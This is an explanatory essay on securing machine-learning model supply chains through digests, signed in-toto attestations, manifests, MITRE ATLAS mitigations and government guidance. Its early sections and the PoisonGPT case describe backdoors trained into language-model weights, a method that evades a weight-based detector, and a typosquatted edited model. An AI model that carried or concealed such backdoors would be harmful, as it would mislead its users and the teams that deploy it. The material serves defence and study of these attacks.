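# Attestation, policy and provenance for trusting machine-learning models

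## Artifacts, metadata, attestations and policies

Software supply-chain security means checking where a program came from and whether anyone altered it before it reached its users. Two frameworks, in-toto and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), distinguish between artifacts (the files), metadata (information about the files), attestations (signed statements in which a named party vouches for that information) and policies (the rules by which a recipient decides what to accept). The same division suits machine-learning models, which also reach most of their users as files that someone else made.

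Suppose a team wants to run its own language model. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose maker publishes the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. This base model has 8 billion weights at two bytes each, so the download is 16 GB. The team fine-tunes the model by training it further on a private dataset, which produces a second set of weights of the same size. It tests the fine-tuned model, then compresses the weights to roughly four bits each, about 4 GB in all. It serves the compressed model from a container image, a package containing a program and everything the program needs to run.

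The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, names the parties in such a chain in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). A producer makes a model, a distributor such as Hugging Face stores it and passes it on, and a consumer uses it. The team is a consumer when it downloads the base model and becomes a producer when it fine-tunes it. If another department or a customer then uses the fine-tuned model, the team should give them the same evidence it would have liked to receive with the base model.

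### Why a consumer cannot judge the weights by looking

An attacker can hide ordinary malware in a model's files so that loading the model runs it. Malware scanners are the first defence against this. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such malware from a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into the weights and that appears only when the input contains some trigger. A backdoor contains no malicious code for a scanner to find, and a test exposes it only if the tester happens to include the trigger.

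Researchers have therefore tried to find backdoors in the weights themselves, with some success on small models. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned a 270-million-parameter model many times, sometimes adding a backdoor that made the model write code that sent web requests to a different host. A script wrote a one-page summary of how each fine-tune had changed the weights. From these summaries, a large language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and only 7 of 320 clean ones. But it flagged none of 48 backdoored models fine-tuned with adapters, which are small added matrices that leave the original weights unchanged, and it never found a backdoor that changed only one character of the host name.

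Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger phrase from the weights for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Khilar then trained the backdoor as an attacker might, with a penalty on the statistic that the detector computes. Recovery fell to zero, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, spent several years on detecting backdoors. In its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that weight analysis does best on smaller models for which the inspector has reference models, and degrades significantly on large ones. Searching for an input that triggers the backdoor worked better as models grew, but needed much more computation. Khilar reviews proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker can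 plant backdoors that no efficient inspection of the parameters will detect. These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights, so they do not cover an attacker who can only slip poisoned examples into someone else's fine-tuning data.

The base model is harder for the team to check than its own fine-tune. Both detection methods subtract a trusted earlier model from the suspect one and examine the difference. The team could do this for its fine-tune if it trusted the base model. But the base model has no trusted predecessor, and its producer controlled every weight, which is the situation the proofs describe.

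Even a perfect backdoor detector would not show who trained the model, on what data or under what licence. As CoSAI points out, consumers often cannot inspect the training data or the training process. They have to rely on claims by people who were present during training, so they need to know who made each claim and exactly which files it covers.

### The four parts

A consumer turns to each part for a different question:

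- Artifact: which bytes are we talking about?
- Metadata: what does anyone claim about those bytes?
- Attestation: who makes the claim, and will they put their name to it?
- Policy: is that enough for us?

An artifact is a file or set of files that a process consumes or produces. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), Google's account of its own practice, counts datasets, code libraries, container images and models as artifacts. A name is a poor way to identify an artifact, because a distributor can later put different files under the same name. A digest, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the bytes of a file, is more reliable. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing one weight in a 16 GB file of 8 billion weights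 gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest, so those 64 characters are enough to identify the file.

Metadata is information about an artifact, such as its digest, source, licence, inputs or test scores. Most of what people read about a model is metadata, including the model card, the descriptive page that a producer publishes next to the weights. An ordinary model card is not an attestation, even if it is accurate, because it has no signature and refers to the model only by name. Someone who breaks into the producer's account can rewrite the card, and the weights can be swapped without changing it.

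An attestation is a signed statement by a named party that something is true of an artifact with a given digest. Signing uses a pair of keys, which are two mathematically related numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the statement. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature against the statement, and the check fails if someone has altered the statement or signed it with another key. A signature does not conceal the statement or show who owns the public key, so the consumer has to learn the owner's identity some other way.

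People have signed files for decades without attestations. SLSA's *Software attestations* explains the difference: a signature placed directly on a file conveys a single bit of information, and signer and recipient have to agree beforehand on what the bit means. It might mean that the signer built the file, or that the signer approved it for release. An attestation spells the meaning out, so one key can serve for any number of different claims. (The word also has an older use in hardware security, where a processor signs a statement about the code that it is running.)

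A policy is a consumer's set of rules for which attestations an artifact needs, who must sign them and what they must contain. A program called a verifier checks the signatures and digests and applies the rules. The team's policy for base models might require the download's digest to be signed with the producer's key and the model's licence to be on an approved list. It might also forbid models in pickle format, a Python file format that can run code when loaded. That rule needs no attestation, because the verifier can check the format directly. Policies differ between consumers, so a hospital may well reject a model that a hobbyist accepts on the same evidence.

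Attestations are useful even when a team trains and stores its models in-house. SLSA advises against inferring a file's origin from who can write to the store, such as assuming that every model came from the training cluster because only that cluster has write access. Access settings are hard to get right and harder to maintain, and sooner or later someone gets write permission who should not have it. With a signed record of how each file was produced, a mistake in the settings is no longer enough to let a stray file through.

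### One statement, field by field

The most widely used format for attestations is the in-toto statement. Suppose that the team has finished fine-tuning and wants to record what went into the new weights. The statement could look like this, with shortened digests and with predicate fields made up for the example:

```
{
  "_type": "(URI for in-toto Statement, version 1)",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "team-8b-finetuned",
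      "digest": { "sha256": "4be1...90c7" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "(URI for a training-record format)",
  "predicate": {
    "baseModel":      { "sha256": "a73f...21de" },
    "dataset":        { "sha256": "0c58...f6b2" },
    "trainingScript": { "gitCommit": "7d19...e04a" }
  }
}
```

The `_type` field identifies the version of the statement format, so that a verifier knows how to read the rest.

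The `subject` is the artifact, or list of artifacts, that the claim is about. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, verifiers match subjects purely by digest. The name is optional, and the producer and consumer decide what it means. A subject may have digests from several algorithms, and a match on any one of them is enough, so a consumer who accepts a broken algorithm alongside SHA-256 has only the protection of the broken one. The specification leaves the producer and consumer to agree on which algorithms are acceptable.

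The `predicateType` identifies the format of the claim, and the `predicate` contains the claim itself. A verifier uses the type to determine which fields to expect and what they mean. The in-toto maintainers keep a vetted set of predicate types for common uses, and anyone can propose another. The predicate in the example refers to three other artifacts by digest. If the producer of the base model has published a statement whose subject is `a73f...21de`, a verifier can examine that statement next, and in this way trace the fine-tuned model back to its sources.

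The statement's signature is stored in an outer layer, the envelope, for which in-toto and SLSA use a format called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). JFrog's *Evidence Envelope* shows its contents: the encoded statement, a label for the type of content, and a list of signatures, each with an identifier for its key. SLSA recommends that the signature also protect the label, so that nobody can pass off one kind of message as another.

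When the fine-tuned model arrives somewhere with this envelope attached, the verifier does the following:

1. It checks that the signature is valid and belongs to a signer whom the policy accepts for this kind of claim.
2. It computes the digest of the file on disk and compares it with the subject.
3. It reads the predicate type and stops if the policy has no use for it.
4. It compares the predicate with the policy, for example by looking up the base model's digest in a list of approved ones.

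The envelope protects a statement from alteration, but it does not prevent deletion, as *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) notes about the same format. A distributor could pass on a model without the attestation that records a failed test, and the consumer would see no sign of the omission. A sensible policy therefore requires specific attestations and treats a missing one as a failure.

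### Where the format comes from

in-toto began as academic work on attacks that slip in between well-protected steps. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *in-toto*, give the example of Linux Mint, an operating system. Attackers broke into a web server and redirected downloads to a modified disk image. Every package in the image carried a signature, but nothing checked the image as a whole.

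Their remedy, in-toto, starts with a layout, a document in which the project owner lists the steps of the process and who may carry out each one. The person or machine that performs a step signs a record of its input and output files. The user's software then checks that the owner signed the layout, that the layout has not expired, that the right party signed the record of each step, and that the files leaving one step are the files entering the next. For the team, this last check means that the weights entering compression must have the same digest as the weights that left fine-tuning. Torres-Arias and colleagues found, in their own analysis of three deployments, that in-toto could have addressed between 83% and 100% of the historical attacks they considered.

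The statement format came later, as part of the in-toto Attestation Framework. According to in-toto's *Specifications*, the framework is a separate development that a future version of the original specification will absorb. The name "in-toto" therefore refers to both a method for checking a whole sequence of steps and a format for single claims. Many tools use only the format.

SLSA uses the format. Google introduced SLSA in 2021, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) now maintains it, according to SignPath's *SLSA Attestations*. SLSA grades how well a producer protects the process that turns source code into software. It also defines a predicate for provenance, which records where an artifact came from, who made it, by what process and from which inputs. Its levels used to cover every aspect of the supply chain at once. OpenSSF's *Draft Version 1.0 of SLSA Open for Comments*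 (2023) announced their division into separate tracks, beginning with one for builds.

The current version of SLSA is 1.2, released in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). It added a second track, for writing and reviewing source code, and the project is working on two more, for build environments and dependencies. An old draft page for version 1.1 still has a banner that lists 1.0 as current. Sigstore, also mentioned often, lets people sign with short-lived keys tied to an identity they already have and records the signatures in a public log.

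### Three kinds of claim, and what a signature adds to them

CoSAI sorts the claims that a party can make about a model into three kinds:

- An integrity claim ties the model to a digest. The base model's producer states that the release has digest `a73f...21de`.
- A provenance claim gives the process and the inputs. The team states that it made the fine-tuned model from that base, this dataset and this script.
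- A property claim covers anything else that is true of the model, for example its score on a particular test.

Integrity and provenance claims are familiar from ordinary software. CoSAI adds property claims because a model's history is only of limited help in understanding its behaviour. In CoSAI's scheme, all three kinds of claim end with "as attested by identity A".

That ending comes from what CoSAI calls the claimant model. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* explains it using a fictional phone maker. The company is the claimant. By signing each software update, it claims that the update has a certain digest and a unique version number, works correctly, and has no known weaknesses. The update program on the customer's phone is the believer, which installs the update because of those claims. If a thief steals the company's private key, the thief can sign a malicious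 update and the phone will install it. Publishing every signature in a log does not prevent this on its own, because the thief can write to the log too.

The guide's answer is to ask, for each claim separately, who is in a position to check it and who will act if the check fails. Only the company knows which releases are genuine. Anyone can look for duplicate version numbers. A security firm can examine the update for malware, and a regulator can impose a fine. (The guide calls the party that checks a claim a "verifier", which is confusing, because in in-toto and SLSA a verifier only establishes that the signature and digest are in order and that the policy is met.)

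The same exercise gives uneven results for the team's model. Any consumer can recompute a digest. A consumer with the weights and the test set can rerun a test, although producers often keep test sets private. Provenance is harder to check because nobody outside the team can see the private dataset, and repeating the training would be expensive and would probably not reproduce the same bytes. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) lists this non-determinism among the reasons why conventional defences fall short for AI, and also finds no protocol for attestation across organisations. An outsider therefore has little more than the signer's word for most provenance claims.

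According to Kainan and Hershman, a valid signature shows that a particular signer produced the statement in this form, but not that the statement is true or complete. Taken alone, CoSAI's claim that consumers "can believe the information contained in the attestation" once the signature checks out is therefore too strong. The signature does give consumers someone to hold responsible. CoSAI relies on this too, since its remedy for a false claim is that consumers withdraw their trust from the claimant. That remedy works only after someone has discovered the falsehood, and it does little against a producer who planned to deceive from the start. SLSA expressly excludes organisations that intentionally produce malicious software from its scope. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) similarly warns consumers against automatically treating provenance records or bills of materials as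 proof that a system is safe.

Signatures largely remove the need to trust the distributor. If the team knows the producer's public key and checks the signature, a dishonest distributor cannot alter the base model unnoticed. CoSAI regards that risk as completely eliminated. The distributor can still hand out an outdated release with a valid signature, so a careful policy also checks the version.

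### What arises at each stage

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) observes that producers rarely bind their claims about training and release to the artifacts cryptographically, and proposes two lists of claims that they should bind. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and the run itself. Release claims cover the digest, file format, any embedded code, the results of malware scans and tests, and the permissions the model needs to run. A gate in front of each trusted environment checks the claims and then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact. This short position paper includes a plan for measuring the gate but no results yet, though its lists are a good starting point for deciding what to record.

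The table applies them to the team's model, with compression counted as part of deployment. The base model is at the top, with whatever attestations its producer has supplied, if any.

| Stage | Artifacts used | Artifacts produced | Attestations | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Base weights (16 GB), private dataset, training script, software environment | Fine-tuned weights (16 GB) | Integrity: digest of the new weights. Provenance: digests of base model and dataset, script version, environment, settings, times of the run | The team's training system |
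| Evaluation | Fine-tuned weights, test set, test code | File of results | Property: scores of the weights with this digest on this version of the test | The team's test system, or an outside tester |
| Deployment: compression | Fine-tuned weights, conversion program | Compressed weights (about 4 GB) | Integrity: digest of the compressed weights. Provenance: digest of the fine-tuned weights, program version, settings. Property: scores after compression | The system that runs the conversion |
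| Deployment: service | Compressed weights, serving software | Container image | Integrity: digest of the image. Property: file format, embedded code, scan results, permissions needed. Also a signed record that the model met the policy | The team's release system; the verifier, for the last item |

A team can easily leave out test scores for the compressed model because it has already tested the original and thinks of compression as packaging. The test attestation has the digest of the 16 GB file as its subject, and the compressed 4 GB file has a different digest, so a verifier will find no test results for the compressed model. The team can either run the tests again or write a policy that accepts the earlier scores based on the conversion record. Such a policy assumes that compression did not change the model's behaviour in any way that matters, and the conversion record contains no evidence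 of that.

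## What MITRE recommends against a compromised model supply chain

Attackers can exploit each stage of the team's project in a different way. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. MITRE calls each attack method a technique and each defence a mitigation, and gives each one a number. It also rates the maturity of each technique as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, where Realized means that attackers have used the technique in a real incident.

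### Six ways to compromise the chain

Technique AML.T0010, AI Supply Chain Compromise, covers attackers who get into a system through the parts of its supply chain that are unique to AI. In the July 2026 version of the catalogue it has six branches:

- Hardware (Feasible): the attacker tampers with the graphics processors or other chips that run the model.
- AI software (Realized): the attacker targets a framework such as PyTorch, a program that serves models, or any package that these depend on. This may mean breaking into a legitimate package or publishing a malicious one under a confusing name. Some attackers register package names that language models tend to invent when they write code.
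- Data (Realized): the attacker poisons a public dataset, or alters the labels that an outside firm adds to a private one.
- Model (Realized): the attacker tampers with an open model that other people download and fine-tune, either by putting malware in the file or by changing how the model behaves.
- Container registry (Demonstrated): the attacker overwrites an image in the victim's own store and keeps its name, so that automated systems fetch the attacker's version.
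- AI agent tool (Realized): the attacker offers a malicious tool for AI agents to call. MITRE added this branch in March 2026 and cites a tool that stole private user data.

The first five apply to the team as it stands. The sixth will matter if it ever lets its model call outside tools.

The best-known case in the software branch lasted from 25 to 30 December 2022. Someone uploaded a malicious package to Python's public package index under the same name as a component of PyTorch's nightly test builds. The installer gave the public package priority over the genuine one on PyTorch's own server, so people who installed the nightly build on Linux in the usual way got the malicious component. Nobody had altered PyTorch itself, so a user who checked only its digest would have found nothing wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), an intelligence and cyber security agency, mentions a similar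 case from 2024, in which attackers compromised a published AI library and its users unknowingly installed software that mined cryptocurrency.

For the model branch, MITRE has a case study called PoisonGPT. As a demonstration, researchers at Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The edited model's accuracy on a toxic-language benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%. The researchers then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, which leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI. Hugging Face disabled the uploaded copy after the researchers disclosed the experiment.

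Real attackers have mostly used malware. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite a JFrog report on malicious Hugging Face models aimed at data scientists. JFrog called these "backdoors" in the older sense, meaning that loading the file ran code that let the attacker into the machine. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, research from 2025 found that people were still getting such files past the security checks of popular sharing platforms.

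### The mitigations

MITRE links 11 brief, general mitigations to AML.T0010 or one of its branches. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) defines mitigations as "security concepts and classes of technologies" that can prevent a technique from succeeding, so the reader still has to choose a tool and write the procedure.

Verify AI Artifacts (M0014) and Code Signing (M0013) are the two mitigations that deal with altered files. Under M0014, an organisation checks the cryptographic checksum, or digest, of every AI artifact. Under M0013, it enforces signatures on software and model files so that untrusted code cannot run. MITRE also recommends that developers sign the parts of a bill of materials that track where models and data came from. The description of M0014 mentions only checksums, but the notes that link it to AML.T0010 include "proper checking of signatures". The difference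 matters because anyone, including an attacker, can easily compute a correct checksum for a malicious file.

Other mitigations involve examining the files' contents. Sanitize Training Data (M0007) means finding and removing poisoned examples before training. Validate AI Model (M0008) means testing a model for backdoor triggers, data leakage and adversarial influence, then watching for drift that could indicate tampering. Passing these tests is fairly weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, because the tester may never have tried the trigger. For example, PoisonGPT would probably have passed unless a tester had asked it about the moon landing.

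Vulnerability Scanning (M0016) belongs with these, but MITRE does not link it to the supply-chain entry (AML.T0010). MITRE links it instead to User Execution (AML.T0011), the later step in which the victim loads the malicious file, and to an entry about attackers publishing poisoned artifacts. A team that downloads models and looks up only the supply-chain entry will miss scanning, which is the main defence against the malware that JFrog found.

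MITRE advises scanning pickle files for calls that could run code, start new processes or open network connections. It also says a scanner should be able to handle damaged files. The pickle loader carries out a file's instructions in order, so malicious code near the beginning runs before the loader reaches the damage. A scanner that needs an intact file may fail to scan a damaged one.

MITRE's entry on unsafe AI artifacts (AML.T0011.000), revised in July 2026, covers the small files that come with the weights, such as configuration files and chat templates. A chat template arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. A malicious one can change the model's answers using only features that the serving software intentionally supports, so there is no unsafe call for a scanner to find. The team should therefore check the digests of these files too, although they make up a tiny fraction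 of the 16 GB.

AI Bill of Materials (M0023) and Maintain AI Dataset Provenance (M0025) both call for keeping records. The first is a full list of the artifacts and resources used to build a system, which lets an organisation quickly find out whether a newly reported vulnerability affects it. The second is a history of each dataset, including its source and every modification.

Unlike MITRE's other recommendations, AI Red Team (M0035), added in July 2026, tests the defences. Authorised staff introduce an untrusted package, dataset, model or agent tool through the organisation's normal channels and see whether anything stops it. For a model, they check provenance, scanning, signing, approval, isolation and rollback.

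The remaining four have less to do with evidence about a model:

- Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (M0005) restricts who can reach model stores and training data.
- AI Model Distribution Methods (M0017) suggests serving models from the cloud, because someone could repackage an app on a customer's device with a malicious model inside.
- Predictive AI Ensembles (M0006) combines several different models so that a flaw in one matters less. It suits classifiers better than a team that serves a single language model.
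- Generative AI Guardrails (M0020) filters what goes into and comes out of a running model. MITRE's only stated reason for linking it to AML.T0010 is that guardrails can detect harmful code in a model's output.

The table lists the lifecycle phases that MITRE assigns to each mitigation. "Planning" is the phase MITRE calls Business and Data Understanding. The last column sorts the mitigations by the four parts, a grouping MITRE does not use.

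| Mitigation | Linked to | Lifecycle phases | Part it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain AI Dataset Provenance (M0025) | Data | Planning, data preparation | Metadata: history of each dataset |
| AI Bill of Materials (M0023) | Whole entry | Planning, data preparation, model engineering | Metadata: list of components |
| Verify AI Artifacts (M0014) | Whole entry, data | Planning, data preparation, model engineering | Metadata: digests to compare |
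| Sanitize Training Data (M0007) | Data | Planning, data preparation, monitoring | Artifact: a cleaned dataset |
| Control Access at Rest (M0005) | Data, model | Planning, data preparation, model engineering, evaluation | Artifact: protection of the stored files |
| Vulnerability Scanning (M0016) | Other entries only | Data preparation, model engineering | Metadata: scan results |
| Predictive AI Ensembles (M0006) | AI software, model | Model engineering | Artifact: additional models |
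| Validate AI Model (M0008) | Model | Evaluation, monitoring | Metadata: test results |
| Code Signing (M0013) | AI software, model | Deployment | Attestation, and a policy in so far as someone enforces it |
| AI Model Distribution Methods (M0017) | Model | Deployment | Artifact: control over where copies are |
| Generative AI Guardrails (M0020) | Whole entry | Model engineering, evaluation, deployment, monitoring | Policy, but for inputs and outputs rather than for accepting a model |
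| AI Red Team (M0035) | Whole entry, AI software, data, model, agent tool | All six | Metadata: findings about the other defences |

Half of the twelve mitigations supply metadata, and only Code Signing supplies attestations. MITRE links no mitigations specifically to the hardware or container-registry branches, so they are covered only by the four linked to the whole entry. A simple solution to the container problem is for the team's servers to fetch the image by digest instead of by name, so that an attacker gains nothing by overwriting the name.

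### What the list leaves open

MITRE does not specify where the reference checksum for M0014 should come from. If the team copies it from the web page where it downloads the base model, an attacker who has taken over the producer's account can replace both the model and the checksum, and the check will pass. Such a check can detect only a damaged download. The reference checksum has to reach the team by a route that the attacker does not control, such as a statement signed with a key that the team already trusts. The team could also record the checksum when it first approves the model, which protects against later changes but not against a file that was already compromised.

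Code Signing has a similar gap. MITRE asks organisations to enforce "properly signed model files" but doesn't say whose signature to accept. Mithril could have created a key for EleuterAI and signed PoisonGPT with it, and the signature would have been valid. To catch this, a consumer needs a list that pairs each producer with its key or identity, and a rule that rejects any other signature on that producer's models. Someone has to compile the list and update it when producers change their keys.

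The two record-keeping mitigations work best for an organisation's own models. An organisation can write a bill of materials for its fine-tune, but not for the base model. If the base model's producer publishes nothing, the organisation must either accept the missing record or use another model. MITRE does not advise consumers on when to reject a model for lacking a record.

The phases in the table could also mislead a team that followed them literally. MITRE assigns M0014 to planning, data preparation and model engineering, but not to deployment. The team compresses its model during deployment, so it would check the 16 GB weights and then serve an unchecked 4 GB file. Code Signing does apply at deployment, but it helps here only if the system that compresses the model signs the compressed file.

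### SAFE-AI and the NIST controls

MITRE does not appear to have published a separate paper on compromised model supply chains. The supply-chain papers listed on its System of Trust website, including *Deliver Uncompromised* (2021), are about software and suppliers in general. The nearest equivalent is *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework for securing whole AI systems. It connects the threats in ATLAS to security controls that US federal agencies already have to consider.

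Those controls come from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Agencies choose controls from it under NIST's Risk Management Framework, a seven-step process that includes assessing whether the controls work. NIST had not yet revised the catalogue for AI when Kressel and colleagues wrote, and they worried that assessors used to conventional systems would overlook threats specific to AI. They propose keeping the catalogue and the process, and adding guidance to the Prepare, Select and Assess steps. In the Prepare step, for example, an agency would bring in AI specialists and reconsider how much AI-related risk it will accept.

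The framework divides a system into four elements, and an organisation has to address each risk in at least one of them. In the team's case they would be:

- Environment: the servers, storage and network that the team uses for training and serving.
- AI platform: the operating system, PyTorch, the serving software and the application.
- AI model: the base, fine-tuned and compressed weights.
- AI data: the private dataset.

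For each threat, Kressel and colleagues track which controls address it in each element, discuss the risk that remains, and supply interview questions for assessors. The questions often differ between elements even when the control is the same. For example, an assessor checking integrity might ask how the team verifies its Python packages and, separately, how it verifies the weights.

NIST's catalogue includes a policy, in the sense used here, on whose signatures to accept for software. Control CM-14, Signed Components, requires an organisation to block the installation of designated software and firmware unless they are signed with a certificate the organisation has approved. An agency that wanted the same protection for models would have to include files of weights among the designated components.

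Kressel and colleagues do not promise that controls will make a downloaded model safe. Training is so expensive that most organisations will run other people's models "with little or no method of determining the risks", and vendors do not describe their training data well enough to change that. If a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, they advise treating the model as sensitive too, because someone may be able to extract the information by querying it. The team's fine-tuned weights therefore need much the same protection as its private dataset, and the team should assume that the compressed copy does too. This limits which outside testers could receive the weights.

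### The joint government guidance

Government agencies have since written their own advice for organisations that buy or build AI systems. The Australian Signals Directorate released the first version, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, in October 2025. A revised version followed on 5 March 2026, with partner agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American partner, the National Security Agency (NSA), released the guidance the same month, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*.

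The revision added three recommendations that matter for a team that downloads models and data:

- Require and maintain an AI bill of materials, alongside one for ordinary software.
- Keep a registry of the specific model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved.
- Quarantine outside data on isolated systems until it has passed basic tests.

Both versions of the guidance match individual risks to NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning. The revised version also maps the guidance as a whole to the ATLAS technique AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010), and the edition from NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* links to that technique.

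The agencies made some of their claims more cautious in March. In October the Australian Signals Directorate had reported that data poisoning affected around 25% of organisations in research from 2025. The agencies changed this to "several organisations" in March, and neither version names the research, so the figure is best ignored. The October version also described scanners for malware hidden in weights as proven against certain methods. In March the agencies advised users to assess such tools themselves before relying on them.

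The guidance is more practical than ATLAS on several points. The agencies recommend file formats that cannot run code, and note that these rarely have significant downsides. For the hardware branch, where MITRE has no specific mitigation, they call for signed drivers, signed firmware and verified boot, in which a computer checks its own software as it starts. They want buyers to put security requirements into contracts, possibly with a right to audit the supplier. The Australian Signals Directorate says that checksums and signatures only show that data matches what the source published, so they do not reveal modifications made before publication.

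The registry of approved versions is the closest the guidance comes to an acceptance policy. If the team stored the digest of each approved model in its registry and configured its servers to refuse any other model, it could not deploy a model from EleuterAI by accident. But the agencies, like MITRE, don't specify which signers to trust or how much evidence a model needs for approval.

Two of the agencies' suggestions are harder to apply to the team's model. One is to compress, prune or fine-tune a model before use, because changing the weights can disrupt malware hidden in them. The team already does two of these, but the base producer's signature does not cover the changed files, so the team has to verify the download before changing it. The team also should not count on compression to remove a backdoor, because the agencies claim only that these methods help against some attacks.

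MITRE's other suggestion is reproducible builds. A developer releases a model's components with build instructions, and users build the model themselves and compare checksums. This works for much ordinary software, but training is so rarely repeatable to the byte that a mismatch would be very weak evidence of tampering.

### Eight points of attack in the team's project

SLSA's diagram of the software supply chain marks eight points, A to H, where an attacker can interfere. *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., ICML 2025) redraws it for open models, replacing the build with training, the package with the model, and the package registry with the model hub. Researchers have extensively studied attacks through training data, but Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that real and potential attacks cover a much wider surface.

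The producer of the base model has its own points A to H, most of which the team cannot observe. Whatever went wrong there reaches the team at a single point, D, as a compromised dependency. For the team's own fine-tune, the points are as follows:

- A, an unauthorised change to the source. Someone adds poisoned examples to the private dataset or edits the training script. Access control (M0005) reduces the number of people who can do this. Sanitising (M0007) may find the examples, and dataset provenance (M0025) leaves a record of the change.
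- B, a compromised source repository. An attacker takes over the server that holds the dataset and the script, and can rewrite both. Access control is again the first defence. The dataset history helps only if the team signs it or keeps a copy elsewhere, since otherwise the attacker can rewrite that as well.
- C, training from a modified source. The repository is intact, but the training job reads an altered copy of the dataset. Verifying artifacts (M0014) catches this if the job compares the digest of the data it actually reads with the digest of the version that the team reviewed.
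- D, a compromised dependency. The base model or a software package is malicious. This is where the most mitigations apply: signatures (M0013), digests (M0014), scanning (M0016), validation (M0008) and the bill of materials (M0023). If the base model's producer planted a backdoor, though, the signature and digest will both be correct, and validation is the only one of the five with a chance of finding it.
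- E, a compromised training process. An attacker who controls the training machine changes the weights during the run. Access control makes the break-in harder and validation might reveal the result, but no mitigation on MITRE's list protects the run itself. If the training machine also holds the signing key, the attacker can sign the altered weights and record a blameless history for them.
- F, upload of a modified model. Someone puts weights into the team's model store that did not come from the training run. A signature from the training system (M0013) exposes the substitution, as long as the person uploading the file cannot use the same key.
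- G, a compromised model hub. An attacker alters files on the hub or in the team's store. Signatures and digests are at their strongest here, provided that the reference digest is not stored in the same place as the model.
- H, use of a compromised model. The serving system loads a model that it should have refused, such as an impersonation or a version that the team has withdrawn. Code signing helps if there is a list of accepted signers, and the registry of approved versions helps if the server consults it. Guardrails (M0020) may still block some harmful output after everything else has failed.

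A red team (M0035) could try three of these in an afternoon on an isolated copy of the system. It could point a training job at an altered dataset (C), upload a weights file by hand (F), and have the server load a model from an account with a misspelled name (H). If all three attempts succeed, the system's owners are collecting digests and signatures that no step in their process checks.

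## Signing a model so that its files can be checked

A digest is useful only if the person checking the files has the right value, and MITRE's recommendations do not specify how to deliver it. Signing solves this problem. The producer signs a list of digests, and a consumer who already knows the producer's public key or identity can accept the list from any source, even a hub that an attacker controls.

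### From a folder of files to one signature

The team's fine-tuned model is a folder with four weight files of 4 GB each, a tokenizer file and a configuration file. The tokenizer splits text into the units that the model processes, and the configuration describes the shape of the network. To sign the folder, the team would follow roughly the procedure that CoSAI recommends:

1. The signing program lists every file in the folder by its path, leaving out any that the team has told it to ignore.
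2. It computes a digest of each file. If the files are extremely large, it can hash chunks of them separately, so that several processor cores share the work.
3. It puts the list into canonical form, which means writing the same entries in the same order with the same spacing every time. Otherwise two programs could describe identical files with different bytes, and the signature would fit only one of the descriptions.
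4. It hashes the list to get a root digest, a single value that identifies the whole model.
5. It signs the list. The private key has to process only this short text, however large the model is.
6. It saves the list and signature in a small separate file beside the model.
7. Later, the consumer's verifier checks the signature and the signer, hashes the files on disk, and compares the results with the signed list.

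The signed list is the manifest. For the team's model it might contain the following, with shortened, made-up digests:

```
config.json             sha256  2f98...ab06
tokenizer.json          sha256  e13d...7790
weights-1.safetensors   sha256  91d0...3b7e
weights-2.safetensors   sha256  c246...08fa
weights-3.safetensors   sha256  5e7b...d419
weights-4.safetensors   sha256  08ac...62f5

root digest             sha256  4be1...90c7
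```

CoSAI treats the root digest as optional, but including it lets other documents refer to the model by one value, as the training record shown earlier did with its subject, `4be1...90c7`. If the program hashes chunks instead of whole files, the manifest also has to record the chunk size, because a verifier that split the files differently would get different digests.

The team could sign each of the six files separately instead. CoSAI advises against this because consumers would have to fetch and check six signatures, and because the files could get out of sync. If the team released a new version every month, a dishonest distributor could also combine this month's weights with last month's tokenizer, and all six signatures would still be valid. The distributor could also leave out a file without invalidating any signature. A manifest specifies which files belong together, although the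 distributor can still hand out all of last month's release.

### Three altered folders

If an attacker changes one byte of `weights-2.safetensors`, the file's digest changes completely, and the verifier reports a mismatch while the other five files pass. The attacker could write the new digest into the manifest, but then the team's signature would no longer match the manifest. Signing the edited manifest with another key would work only if the consumer had not told the verifier which signer to expect. For this reason, the open-source tool described in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) has default settings for signing but none for verification.

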